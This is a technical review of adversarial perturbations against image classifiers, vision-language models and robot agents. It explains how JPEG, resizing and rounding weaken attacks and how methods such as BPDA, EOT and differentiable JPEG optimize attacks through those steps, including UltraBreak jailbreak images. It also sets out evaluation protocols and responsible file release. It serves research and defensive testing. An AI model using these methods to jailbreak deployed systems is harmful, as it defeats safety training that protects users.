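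This result shows that the processing inside those services did not reliably erase small perturbations. Li, Zhao and colleagues explain earlier failures on commercial models differently. They found that the failed perturbations lacked clear visual content, so the models ignored or misread them. This is a transfer problem, though their evidence does not rule out processing as a second cause. The attack may have solved both problems, because random cropping and resizing during optimization should also make a perturbation more tolerant of similar steps in the service.

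The attacks with high success rates had a different goal from the jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues found to transfer poorly, so the results do not conflict. Vision encoders learn broadly similar representations of what a picture shows, so an image that several open encoders represent as a dog may be represented the same way by a closed one. A jailbreak also has to overcome a particular language model's safety training, which probably varies more between companies.

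Gao and colleagues' test on Tencent's image-analysis service is better evidence that preprocessing weakens attacks on a live service. Taking resizing into account more than doubled the attack's success rate. The attacks with and without this adjustment both targeted the service directly, so poor transfer can't explain the gap, and a filter or model update is an unlikely cause. Part of the advantage depends on measuring perturbations by their L2 norm, as explained in the section on resizing. The test also used image classification, and a chat service that returns free text would give the attacker much less precise feedback.

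## Attacks optimized through the processing steps

When an attack's success rate falls after JPEG compression, that particular perturbation was fragile, but another of the same size might survive. This limits what can be concluded from the low success rates that *MissClick* measured after compression, because its attack did not take compression into account. A claim that compression makes a model robust also needs a test with an attack that does. Even then, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to refute such a claim, whereas a defender has to show that no attack works.

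### Gradients through a processing step

A gradient attack on the whole system f(t(x)) requires computing how a change to the file alters the loss. This can be done exactly for resizing, which multiplies the pixels by a fixed matrix M. If g is the gradient at the model's input, the gradient at the file is Mᵀg. Multiplying by Mᵀ passes each new pixel's gradient back to the old pixels it was computed from, with the same weights. If a resize averages blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, each old pixel receives a quarter of the new pixel's gradient. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the copied pixel receives all of it and the ignored pixels receive none, so the optimizer does not change them. Cropping works the same way.

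Rounding has no useful derivative. Its graph is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so the computed gradient is zero and the optimizer stops. The straight-through estimator avoids this by running the real step forwards and treating it as the identity when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ L(f(t(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), evaluated at z = t(x).

Suppose a pixel value starts at 128 and the optimizer raises it by 0.2 levels per step. After two steps the stored value is 128.4, which rounds to 128, so the model still receives the original value. After the third step it is 128.6, and the model receives 129. The estimator allows small updates to accumulate until they change the rounded value, and the attack always computes its loss on the image that the model would receive.

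Athalye and colleagues treat this as a special case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real step on the forward pass and uses the gradient of a similar, differentiable function on the backward pass. The identity function is a good choice when the step leaves the image nearly unchanged, as rounding and mild compression do. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the approximation on the forward pass as well would simplify the code, but they found this completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

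The third tool is for steps that vary or that the attacker doesn't know. Expectation over transformation (EOT) minimizes the average loss over a distribution T of possible steps:

minimize E over t ~ T of L(f(t(x₀ + δ))), with δ within the budget.

In practice, the attack samples a few random processing steps at each iteration and averages their gradients. With k independent samples, the random error in the averaged gradient is proportional to 1/√k. Rahmatullaev and colleagues used a form of EOT when they replaced the real rounding step with noise that imitates its error.

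| Processing step | Suitable tool | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crop or resize, method known | exact gradient | the attack code uses different weights from the processor |
| Rounding to whole levels | straight-through estimator | the optimizer spends budget on changes too small to survive |
| JPEG, quality known | straight-through estimator, or a smooth version of the rounding | the approximation differs from the real encoder |
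| Settings unknown or random | EOT, combined with the tools above | the real setting lies outside the sampled range |

### Weak processing-aware attacks

An attack optimized through the processing step can still be too weak to show that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues examined a defence by Xie and colleagues that randomly enlarges a 299 × 299 image to at most 330 pixels a side and places it at random on a 331 × 331 background, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues had tested an attack optimized over a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly. They considered an attack over many more combinations computationally impossible. The attack had overfitted to its fixed set, whereas EOT draws new combinations during optimization and reduced the accuracy to 0% with a budget of about 8/255.

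Random sampling does not help with steps that T leaves out. For example, CodecAttack did not include AAC in its optimization, and its attacks on banking speech mostly failed after AAC compression on two of the three models.

Poor gradients caused a similar error with thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds it exceeds. Its designers developed an attack for these discrete inputs, which left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the same budget and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

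They list several warning signs that an attack's gradients are misleading:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Random search succeeds where the gradient attack fails.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- The attack falls short of 100% even with an unlimited budget.

### The transformations of Guo and colleagues

The best-known test of these tools is *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which evaluated five defences for image classifiers. Three were cropping and rescaling, reduction to 3 bits per colour value, and JPEG compression at quality 75. The fourth, total variation minimization, keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs a smooth picture from them. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photos.

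The attackers in their main tests had the classifier's weights but did not know about the transformation. An ordinary ResNet-50 network, which labels 76% of clean ImageNet photos correctly, still labelled 40% to 60% of attacked photos correctly when it averaged its predictions over 30 random crops. Total variation minimization and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed photos and let the attackers use the retrained weights, still without the transformation:

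| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.4% | 41.1% to 49.5% |
| Total variation minimization | 66.3% | 31.4% to 48.4% |
| Quilting | 69.7% | 30.5% to 39.6% |

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG did badly in this second test. Guo and colleagues called them weak defences and had more confidence in the elaborate methods, which are random and hard to differentiate. They correctly said that a transformation's value depends on whether an attacker can include it in the optimization, but they did not run an attack that tried to include one.

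Athalye and colleagues did. They used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both together against the two elaborate methods. At the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered, the strongest defences had kept more than 60% accuracy. The processing-aware attack reduced the accuracy of the strongest one to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. (The perturbation was tiny. Their results table gives a root-mean-square change of 0.005, or 1.3 levels. The text has 0.05, which looks like a misprint because it does not fit the relative size they report.)

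Athalye and colleagues used a different network, Inception V3, for the later attack, but they first reproduced the original results on it, so the network is unlikely to explain the collapse. Their success also depended on knowing the transformation. They note that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't fully know the process. People attacking a commercial service usually lack that knowledge.

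### Differentiable JPEG

JPEG is a chain of linear operations with one rounding step in the middle, so an attacker needs to replace only the rounding. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song (2017) used a cubic approximation:

round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

It differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, halfway between two whole numbers, and its slope is zero only at whole numbers. They optimized images through this version and tested them with a real JPEG encoder, on 1,000 ImageNet photos and a ResNet-50 classifier. The attack had to produce one particular wrong label out of 1,000, with a budget of 7/255:

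| Attack optimized for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four conditions | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The attack in the last row succeeds 84.2% of the time against JPEG compression at quality 50, which almost completely stops the attack in the first row on the same classifier. Shin and Song describe their gain at quality 25 as 691-fold, but the starting rate of 0.1% represents a single photo, so the absolute rates are more informative.

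In the second row, images optimized for quality 25 mostly failed at every other setting and almost never worked when left uncompressed. The combined attack avoided this by giving more weight during optimization to the conditions where it was doing worst. Shin and Song tested it only at the settings it was optimized for, so its performance at quality 60, or with another program's quantization tables, is unknown.

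Other versions apply the straight-through estimator to the rounding step. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this method to perturb personal photos so that image generators can't learn a face from them. It finds that the gradient is non-zero at every pixel, compared with exactly zero at every pixel for standard JPEG.

A non-zero gradient can still be misleading. If the gradient calculation treats rounding as the identity, dividing and multiplying by the step size cancel out, and the result is the same as if every brightness pattern were equally likely to survive. An optimizer that follows this gradient could keep using its perturbation budget on patterns that the real encoder erases, such as the finest diagonal pattern in the earlier example at quality 50.

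The cubic version has the opposite weakness. Its slope is zero at whole numbers, so it gives almost no gradient for patterns absent from the clean block. If the clean photo has already been through the same compression, this affects nearly every pattern. It also keeps about a tenth of that fine pattern, which real JPEG removes entirely.

*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) compared existing differentiable versions of JPEG and proposed one that matches real JPEG more closely. Its peak signal-to-noise ratio against real JPEG output is higher than the best earlier version's by 3.47 decibels on average and by up to 9.51 decibels at strong compression, which correspond to pixel errors about one third and two thirds smaller. According to the paper's project page, earlier versions left out some of the encoder's rounding operations and limits, which matters most at low quality.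 For example, the usual formula turns a quantization step of 99 into 495 at quality 10, but ordinary JPEG files cap steps at 255. A coefficient of 200 would round to zero with a step of 495, but the real encoder rounds it up to 255.

An attacker who doesn't know the JPEG quality setting can sample many settings or estimate the real one. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) builds a differentiable imitation of a platform's processing and uses data to choose the imitation's JPEG quality. For face recognition, *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) produces perturbations with less fine detail, so compression removes less of them at any quality setting.

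### An approximation that did not help

Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, used a much cruder version of JPEG. They converted the picture to brightness and colour channels, blurred each one and converted it back, leaving out the blocks, the frequency transform and the rounding. The attacks aimed for a chosen label on an Inception V3 classifier, with a budget of 16 levels:

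| JPEG quality | Ordinary attack | Attack through the blur |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| 70 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Approximating JPEG with a blur made no meaningful difference. Shin and Song's attack, optimized for JPEG quality 75 alone, reached a 94.6% success rate with a budget of 9/255. The networks and optimizers differed, but the quality of the approximation is the most likely reason for the large gap. A blur weakens fine patterns by a fixed proportion, while JPEG keeps some, enlarges others and deletes the rest.

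Addad and colleagues also used the blur in the forward pass, which Athalye and colleagues warn against. Using real JPEG compression in the forward pass and the blur only in the backward pass might have worked better, but Addad's team did not try this. A reader who saw only their results could easily have concluded that JPEG resists processing-aware attacks.

In the same paper, the attack succeeded when the approximation was exact. Against a defence that actually blurred the picture, an attack optimized through the blur produced the chosen label for 95.4% of images with a budget of 4 levels. The same attacked images produced the chosen label only 3.2% of the time on the same classifier without the blur. Optimizing for both cases at once gave success rates of 98.4% with the blur and 99.9% without it.

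### Vision-language models

Recent work on vision-language models uses random transformations mainly to make attacks transfer between models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, which optimizes one image on Qwen2-VL to make other models answer many different harmful requests. At each step it randomly rotates, scales and moves the image. It also restricts the range of pixel values and penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The loss rewards answers that are close in meaning to the target instead of requiring its exact words.

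An ablation removed all three image constraints together. The rates below are for two sets of harmful requests, and "other models" is the average over four models that the optimization did not use:

| Condition | SafeBench, Qwen2-VL | SafeBench, other models | AdvBench, Qwen2-VL | AdvBench, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15.9% | 40.8% | 10.2% | 25.5% |
| Image without constraints | 89.8% | 52.0% | 63.3% | 29.9% |
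| Full method | 81.6% | 71.8% | 72.7% | 57.6% |

The constraints improve transfer to other models. On SafeBench, the image's gain over text alone rises from 11 points to 31, and on AdvBench from about 4 to 32, though the text-only rate is only a stand-in for a clean baseline. The effect on Qwen2-VL itself is inconsistent, with a loss of 8 points on one set and a gain of 9 on the other.

In a second experiment, on two of the other models, removing only the penalty on sharp differences lowered the average SafeBench rate from 69.4% to 65.9%, while removing all the constraints lowered it to 48.4%. Most of the constraints' benefit therefore seems to come from the random transformations, the restricted pixel range or both.

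Cui and colleagues also found that the transformations produced text-like shapes in the otherwise unstructured image. Such shapes should survive resizing better than fine noise. But UltraBreak's image does not have to stay close to a clean photo, so these results are weak evidence about perturbations limited to 8/255.

Success on the other models is also only indirect evidence about processing. Each of those models has its own processor, so a successful attack must tolerate some differences in resizing as well as in weights, but the study does not test JPEG or rounding. The more direct evidence from multimodal models comes from audio, where CodecAttack's success on one task fell to zero at low bitrates when the optimization left out Opus.

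UltraBreak transferred poorly to larger commercial models. Its success rate was 26% on GPT-5, compared with 24% without an attack, and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 30% without one. Cui and colleagues attribute this to those models being larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, though the services' own processing may also have contributed.

### What the added robustness costs

The extra computation depends on how many versions of the image the attack processes at each step. Shin and Song's combined attack computes four gradients per step, so it takes roughly four times as long as an attack on one version. UltraBreak, which draws new transformation settings at each step, took 7.55 seconds per step, compared with 6.44 for a standard attack without the constraints. The 17% increase also includes the time for its more complicated loss.

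The perturbation may also have to be larger overall. In one of Shin and Song's tests, both attacks were limited to 7/255 per pixel, but the combined attack had an average L2 norm of 4.41, compared with 3.89 for the ordinary one.

The loss of success on uncompressed images was only 2 points in that test, but it was larger when the perturbation budget was small. With a budget of 1/255 and any wrong label counting as a success, the ordinary attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on uncompressed images to 1.6%, and the combined attack reduced it to 9.1%. At quality 25, accuracy was 27.9% under the combined attack and 12.9% under an attack optimized only for that setting. At 3/255, the difference on uncompressed images was less than one point. Apparently only a larger perturbation can satisfy all the conditions at once.

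These computing demands affect how to compare the two kinds of attack. If both get the same number of iterations, the processing-aware attack may stop before it converges, which would make the processing step look more protective than it is. Athalye and colleagues argue against artificially limiting an attacker's computation, since a defence that only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the model more robust.

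## Designing and reporting a test that models these steps

An evaluator can find where an attack loses its effect by optimizing each perturbation once and testing the same images at five stages leading to a deployed model. Each stage adds processing to the one before. The prompts, generation settings and judge stay the same throughout, and the model changes only at the last stage.

| Stage | What the evaluator tests | What a success supports |
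|---|---|---|
| Array | the floating-point array, sent through the attack's own preprocessing code | the model has a weakness near the clean input |
| Rounded array | the same array in whole levels | an 8-bit image can carry the attack |
| Saved file | a PNG, reloaded through the model's official processor | the file works against anyone who runs this open model with that processor |
| Processed file | the file after a stated resize or compression, then the official processor | the attack survives that particular route |
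| Service | the file, uploaded to a deployed product | the product was vulnerable on the day of the test |

For audio, the stages are the floating-point waveform, 16-bit samples, a WAV file reloaded through the official feature extractor, the file after it has passed through a stated codec, and the service.

### What a drop means at each stage

If success falls when the evaluator rounds the array, the likely cause is either that the changes were smaller than half a level or that the optimized image sits in a narrow minimum of the loss. The evaluator can help distinguish the two by counting how many changed values return exactly to their clean value. If almost none do and the attack still fails, the narrow minimum is the better explanation.

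PNG is lossless, so a drop in attack success between the rounded array and the saved file must come from loading or from the official processor. Often the attack code resized, cropped or normalized the image differently from the processor. This is a fault in the attack code, so the evaluator should correct it and optimize the attack again before concluding anything about the model's robustness.

At the processed-file stage, it helps to test resizing and compression separately before combining them in the order a real platform would use, and to try several compression settings. *DRIFT* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with a visible patch in the camera image, measures success at JPEG qualities of 95, 75, 50, 30 and 10. On three of its four sets of simulated tasks, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 12% once quality dropped to about 50 or 60. A test at quality 95 alone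 would have missed most of this decline.

If success drops after compression, the evaluator should also test a processing-aware attack and report it separately, because it uses different images. *DRIFT* raised the ASR at quality 50 from 2% to 28.7% by including JPEG in the optimization. The paper reasonably recommends compression as a simple mitigation but not as a complete defence. The 28.7% figure comes from one adaptive attack, and a stronger one might do better.

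Moving the test to a service usually changes the model as well as the processing. Testing the same open model through a hosting company's API keeps the weights nominally the same as in the earlier stages. A drop in attack success is then more likely to come from the host's processing, though its filters and numerical precision could also differ.

### Controls

The clean image has to go through every stage to provide the baseline. A copy with a random perturbation the same size as the attack should go through them too, to show whether the model is reacting to the optimized pattern or would react to any disturbance of that strength.

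Random noise with the same per-value limit as an attack can still be smaller overall. *MissClick* draws its random noise uniformly from the same budget as the attack, 16/255. Uniform noise has 1/√3, or 58%, of the L2 norm of a perturbation that pushes every value to the limit, so this control may be considerably weaker than the attack. Randomly flipping the sign of each change in the real perturbation avoids the problem because every change keeps its size.

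Randomizing the signs of a perturbation also makes its pattern finer, and JPEG removes fine patterns more readily than broad ones. A mirror image of the perturbation is a useful second control for compression tests because it has the same mix of fine and broad patterns as the original. The evaluator should measure the size of either control again after clipping.

A third control is ordinary task performance at each stage. If compression damages an image so badly that the model can't answer sensible questions about it, a jailbreak will probably fail too, and the low ASR means little. *DRIFT* builds this check into its definition of success. If the robot completes a share C of its tasks on clean images and a share D with the patch, both at the same JPEG quality, then

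ASR = (C − D)/C.

With C at 80% and D at 60%, the ASR is 25%. The clean completion rate stayed between 71% and 100% at every quality, so the drop in ASR did not come from compression disabling the robot.

Evaluators must also decide in advance how to count answers that a script can't read. *MissClick* counts an answer without valid coordinates as a success if the attack only has to cause a wrong click, and as a failure if it has to hit a chosen target. This rule had little effect on the results, because only 5 of 13,164 answers in the wrong-click tests were unreadable. Unreadable answers could be much more common after heavy compression, and the same rule could then count failures caused by the compression as successful attacks.

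### Comparing the arrays at the encoder

With an open model, the evaluator can save the array that reaches the encoder and compare it with the one the attacker intended. Let d be the change the attacker intended at the encoder, meaning the perturbed array minus the clean one. Let d′ be the change that arrives, found by sending both files through the whole pipeline and subtracting. Then

preserved share = (d′·d)/(d·d),

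where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A share of 1 means that the intended pattern arrived at full strength, and 0 means that none of it did. If the attacker intended the changes +8, −8 and the encoder receives +4, −4, the share is (32 + 32)/(64 + 64), or 0.5.

If the share is 0.3 but d′ is as long as d, processing has replaced most of the pattern with distortion rather than just weakening it. The two arrays must have the same shape.

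This check finds coding errors quickly. A 336 × 336 PNG sent to a model with a 336 × 336 input should need no resizing, so the preserved share should be almost exactly what rounding alone leaves. A share of 0.6 would suggest an unexpected resize or crop. But the preserved share does not predict the ASR. For example, AAC nearly eliminated CodecAttack's success on one model while changing the encoder's output only slightly.

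### Repeated trials on a service

On a commercial service, an evaluator cannot inspect the encoder's input, and identical requests may get different answers. Answers can vary even on the researchers' own hardware. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026), a study of models that work on images with tools, found small differences in attack success rate from run to run because GPU arithmetic was not perfectly repeatable. It compared each experimental change with a baseline from the same batch.

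To apply the same idea to a service, the evaluator sends the clean, random and optimized versions of each image in mixed order during the same session, so that a model update or a busy period affects all three. The report should then give the dates, the model's full identifier, every image setting and the route the requests took. The route matters because requests can pass through an intermediary, where software could alter an image. For its tests of model behaviour, *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* used OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models.

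Repeating each prompt reduces the effect of chance on its result but adds less information than new prompts would. With m repeats per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, N answers are worth about

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five repeats of 100 prompts give 500 answers. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth only about 119.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator optimizes one image for each of 100 harmful prompts and tests an open model. The clean images succeed on 20% of prompts at every stage.

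| Stage | ASR | Clean baseline | Gain | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 100% |
| Saved file | 62% | 20% | 42 points | 70% |
| File after JPEG | 24% | 20% | 4 points | 7% |

The retained effect is 42/60 for the saved file and 4/60 after JPEG.

The evaluator next looks for the cause of the saved file's 18-point loss. Suppose the rounded array has an ASR of 79%. Rounding then accounts for only one point of the loss, and the official processor accounts for the other 17. If the preserved share at the encoder is 0.5, the likely cause is a resize with antialiasing that the attack code did not include.

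Because the same prompts appear at every stage, the evaluator can compare results prompt by prompt. Of the 100 prompts, suppose that 19 succeeded on the array but failed from the file, and one did the reverse. With b and c as these two counts and n as the number of prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(20 − 3.24)/100 ≈ 4.1 points.

The 95% interval for the 18-point loss is about 10 to 26 points. Treating the two stages as separate groups of 100 prompts would have given a wider interval of about 6 to 30 points.

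The retained effect needs an interval as well. Give each prompt a score of +1 if the perturbed image succeeds and the clean one fails, −1 if only the clean image succeeds, and 0 if both give the same result. The table shows how many prompts had each combination of scores:

| Score on the array | Score at the later stage | Prompts, saved file | Prompts, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 44 | 7 |
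| +1 | 0 | 17 | 54 |
| 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 35 | 33 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If R is the retained effect, its approximate standard error is

SD(later score − R × array score)/(√n × mean array score),

where SD is the standard deviation over prompts. For the saved file this is 0.392/(10 × 0.60), or about 0.065, which gives a 95% interval of 57% to 83%. After JPEG, the interval is about −4% to 18%.

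The evaluator can therefore conclude that compression removed most, but not necessarily all, of this attack's effect. After JPEG, 8 prompts succeeded only with the perturbed image and 4 only with the clean image, a split that chance could easily produce. The interval for the remaining 4-point gain runs from about −3 to 11 points. With 400 prompts and the same rates, it would run from about 1 to 7 points, and the evaluator could say that a small effect survived. None of these figures measures how well a processing-aware attack would perform.

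If a single universal image is used for all 100 prompts, these intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between optimization runs. Measuring that variation would require several independently optimized images.

Published results show how easily this kind of variation can obscure small differences. Kim and colleagues average three runs for each of their JPEG tests and report the standard deviations, so readers can judge the differences. On InstructBLIP with HarmBench at quality 90, their new attack has an ASR of 71.2% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 66.7% for the older one. With three runs, a 95% interval around 71.2% extends about 9 points in each direction, so the new attack's lead could be chance.

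### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to rebuild the path from the attacker's array to the encoder. The entries on the right are invented examples.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 8/255 per colour value, measured on the saved PNG at 672 × 672 pixels |
| Order of steps | save as PNG, shrink to 336 × 336, compress as JPEG, load with the official processor |
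| Software | library and version for each step, with the processor's configuration file |
| Resizing | bicubic interpolation, antialiasing on |
| Image compression | JPEG quality 75, colour at half resolution in each direction (4:2:0 subsampling) |
| Audio | 16 kHz sample rate, Opus at 32 kbps, encoder version |
| Type of attack | processing-aware for resizing, processing-unaware for JPEG |
| Model | exact version and numerical precision; for a service, the dates, route and image settings |
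| Scoring | judge, number of repeats, and the rule for errors and unreadable answers |

Resizing and JPEG can both enlarge a change, so it matters where the evaluator measures the budget. The simplest way to verify a budget on the file is to subtract the saved clean image from the saved perturbed one at the original size. *MissClick* computes the perturbations in its illustrations this way.

The report should also include default settings. For example, when a script saves an image with a name ending in ".jpg", Pillow compresses it as a JPEG at quality 75 unless the script sets another value. An author who writes only that the images "were saved" may not know that the script compressed them.

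How a paper can word its conclusion depends on the type of attack it tests. *MissClick* states that its compression and blur tests do not establish robustness to an attack optimized through those steps. A sentence like this prevents readers from mistaking a fragile attack for a strong defence.

### Sharing the exact files

Another group can repeat a test only if it has the same files. Posting a perturbed image on a website, pasting it into a slide or sending it through a messaging app may resize or recompress it, in which case the second group would be testing a different attack. Sending the original files in an archive such as a ZIP avoids this.

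A cryptographic hash lets the recipient check the result. SHA-256, a common choice, computes a short code from a file's bytes, and changing even one byte almost certainly changes the code. The hash therefore changes when the metadata does, even if every pixel is the same. It also can't detect differences in decoding, and two libraries can decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixels. A second hash, computed from the decoded pixel array, detects those differences and shows when only the metadata has changed.

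Liu and Lao released 147 perturbed photos, every pair of answers, and a stored copy of the judge's decisions, which is much more than most groups release. Anyone can use the stored decisions to reproduce the published figures exactly, without paying for the judge model. Running the judge again gives slightly different results, with about 5% variation at the level of individual pairs. The released SHA-256 hashes identify the judge's inputs, such as the question and the two answers, so they help to check the scoring. A group that wants to check the photos would need separate hashes of the image files.

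Releasing those photos publicly made sense because the attacker's exact phrase almost never appeared in the answers. But if an image reliably breaks a deployed model's safety training, anyone who has the file can use it as an attack. Researchers who make such images can publish the clean images, the processing code and hashes of the perturbed files, and give the perturbed files only to vetted evaluators. The evaluators can use the hashes to check that they received the original files, and can confirm the results without making the files public.

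### What current benchmarks do

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) collects 13 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences in one toolkit. Five of the attacks use the model's weights to optimize an image, and the other eight use methods such as written text, collages or rearranged pictures. The paper's main text gives the formulas that the optimized attacks minimize but no resize or compression settings, and it does not specify whether the toolkit saves and reloads the images before testing them.

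One of its results therefore has two possible explanations. On MiniGPT-4, the five optimized attacks had ASRs from 15.4% to 62.9%. Jia and colleagues attribute these low rates to their strict definition of success, which requires a harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed answer. That is plausible, since the answers scored low for detail. But if the toolkit reloads saved images, rounding or a mismatched processor could also have weakened the attacks. Comparing ASRs for the array and the saved file would distinguish between these explanations, and a clean baseline would show how much of each rate came from the attack.

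The toolkit's published tests of the 15 defences use none of the optimized attacks and four of the eight others. The results are useful for comparing defences against text and rearranged pictures, but they don't show that a defence stops an optimized perturbation.

Some benchmarks do not need the array stage. *MM-SafetyBench*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, pairs harmful questions with relevant pictures, without optimized perturbations. The pictures come from an image generator or contain written text. Rounding will not affect them much, but low resolution can, so an evaluator should still report the processor and resolution.

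Practice in the other works varies:

| Work | What it tests | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| *MissClick* | models that locate buttons | saved images, in a separate run after the optimization |
| Liu and Lao | vision-language models | 8-bit PNG files |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | confidence scores of vision-language models | images stored in 8 bits, with the answer generated again |
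| *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* | agents that operate a computer | 8-bit PNG files |
| Jia and colleagues | vision-language models | not stated in the main text |
| Li and colleagues | image classifiers | images after each model's official resizing and cropping; saving not stated in the settings |
| Zhang, Yao and colleagues | defences for image classifiers | arrays, deliberately not saved |

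Only one study, which tested classifiers, clearly passed arrays directly, and its researchers explained why. The four multimodal papers that describe this step all used stored 8-bit images. This sample is too small to estimate how common each practice is, and researchers who save their files may be more likely to mention it.

Researchers can also run array-only tests by accident. General-purpose attack libraries such as Foolbox and Torchattacks, which Li and colleagues list among earlier toolkits, return arrays by default, and a script may feed the array straight back into the model without saving it to a file. This would probably make little difference for the main attacks of Li and colleagues, because the steps and the budget are whole numbers of pixel levels, but that reason doesn't apply to their tests with an L2 limit.

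*MMJailBench* (2026) criticizes existing jailbreak benchmarks for reporting a single ASR, which does not show whether a failure comes from the wording of the request, the visual context, the way the picture conveys the instruction or the type of harm. Processing should be on that list too. Two models with equally good safety training can have different ASRs on the same files because one shrinks the files further.

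### Array tests and end-to-end tests

The case for testing only arrays is that they give the attacker every advantage. If a model gave safe answers to every encoder input within 8 levels of a clean one, no file whose processed version stayed within that range could succeed, however the service processed it. That result would also hold after a company changed its image settings, whereas an end-to-end result might be out of date within a month.

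Even a strong array test gives only partial reassurance, because an untested attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Processing can also take an input outside the tested range. Some resizing methods enlarge a perturbation, and an image-scaling attack replaces the whole picture. An array test limited to 8 levels would miss both.

Array tests are weaker evidence when the attack succeeds. An attack success rate of 80% on floating-point arrays shows a real flaw in the model, which matters to people who train models or study why they fail. It doesn't show that users of the deployed system are at risk, because the attacker may have no way to get those exact values into the model. An end-to-end test can show that risk directly, because a file that makes a commercial assistant follow a hidden instruction has worked despite any changes to its pixels along the way.

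An attack that fails in an end-to-end test is much weaker evidence, because the cause of the failure is usually unclear and another attacker might avoid it. A company that tested only end to end could therefore conclude that its model was safe when its image pipeline had only happened to block the attack, then lose that protection when it raised its resolution limit.

The claim should determine which stages to test. A comparison of training methods can reasonably use arrays if the results are labelled as array results. A claim of a practical threat requires testing at least the saved file and the compression that the scenario implies, and a claim about a named product requires a test on that product. If there is time to test only one stage beyond the array, the saved file is the best choice for an open model. This test takes a few lines of code and no paid queries, and it reveals both rounding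 losses and errors in the attack's own preprocessing.
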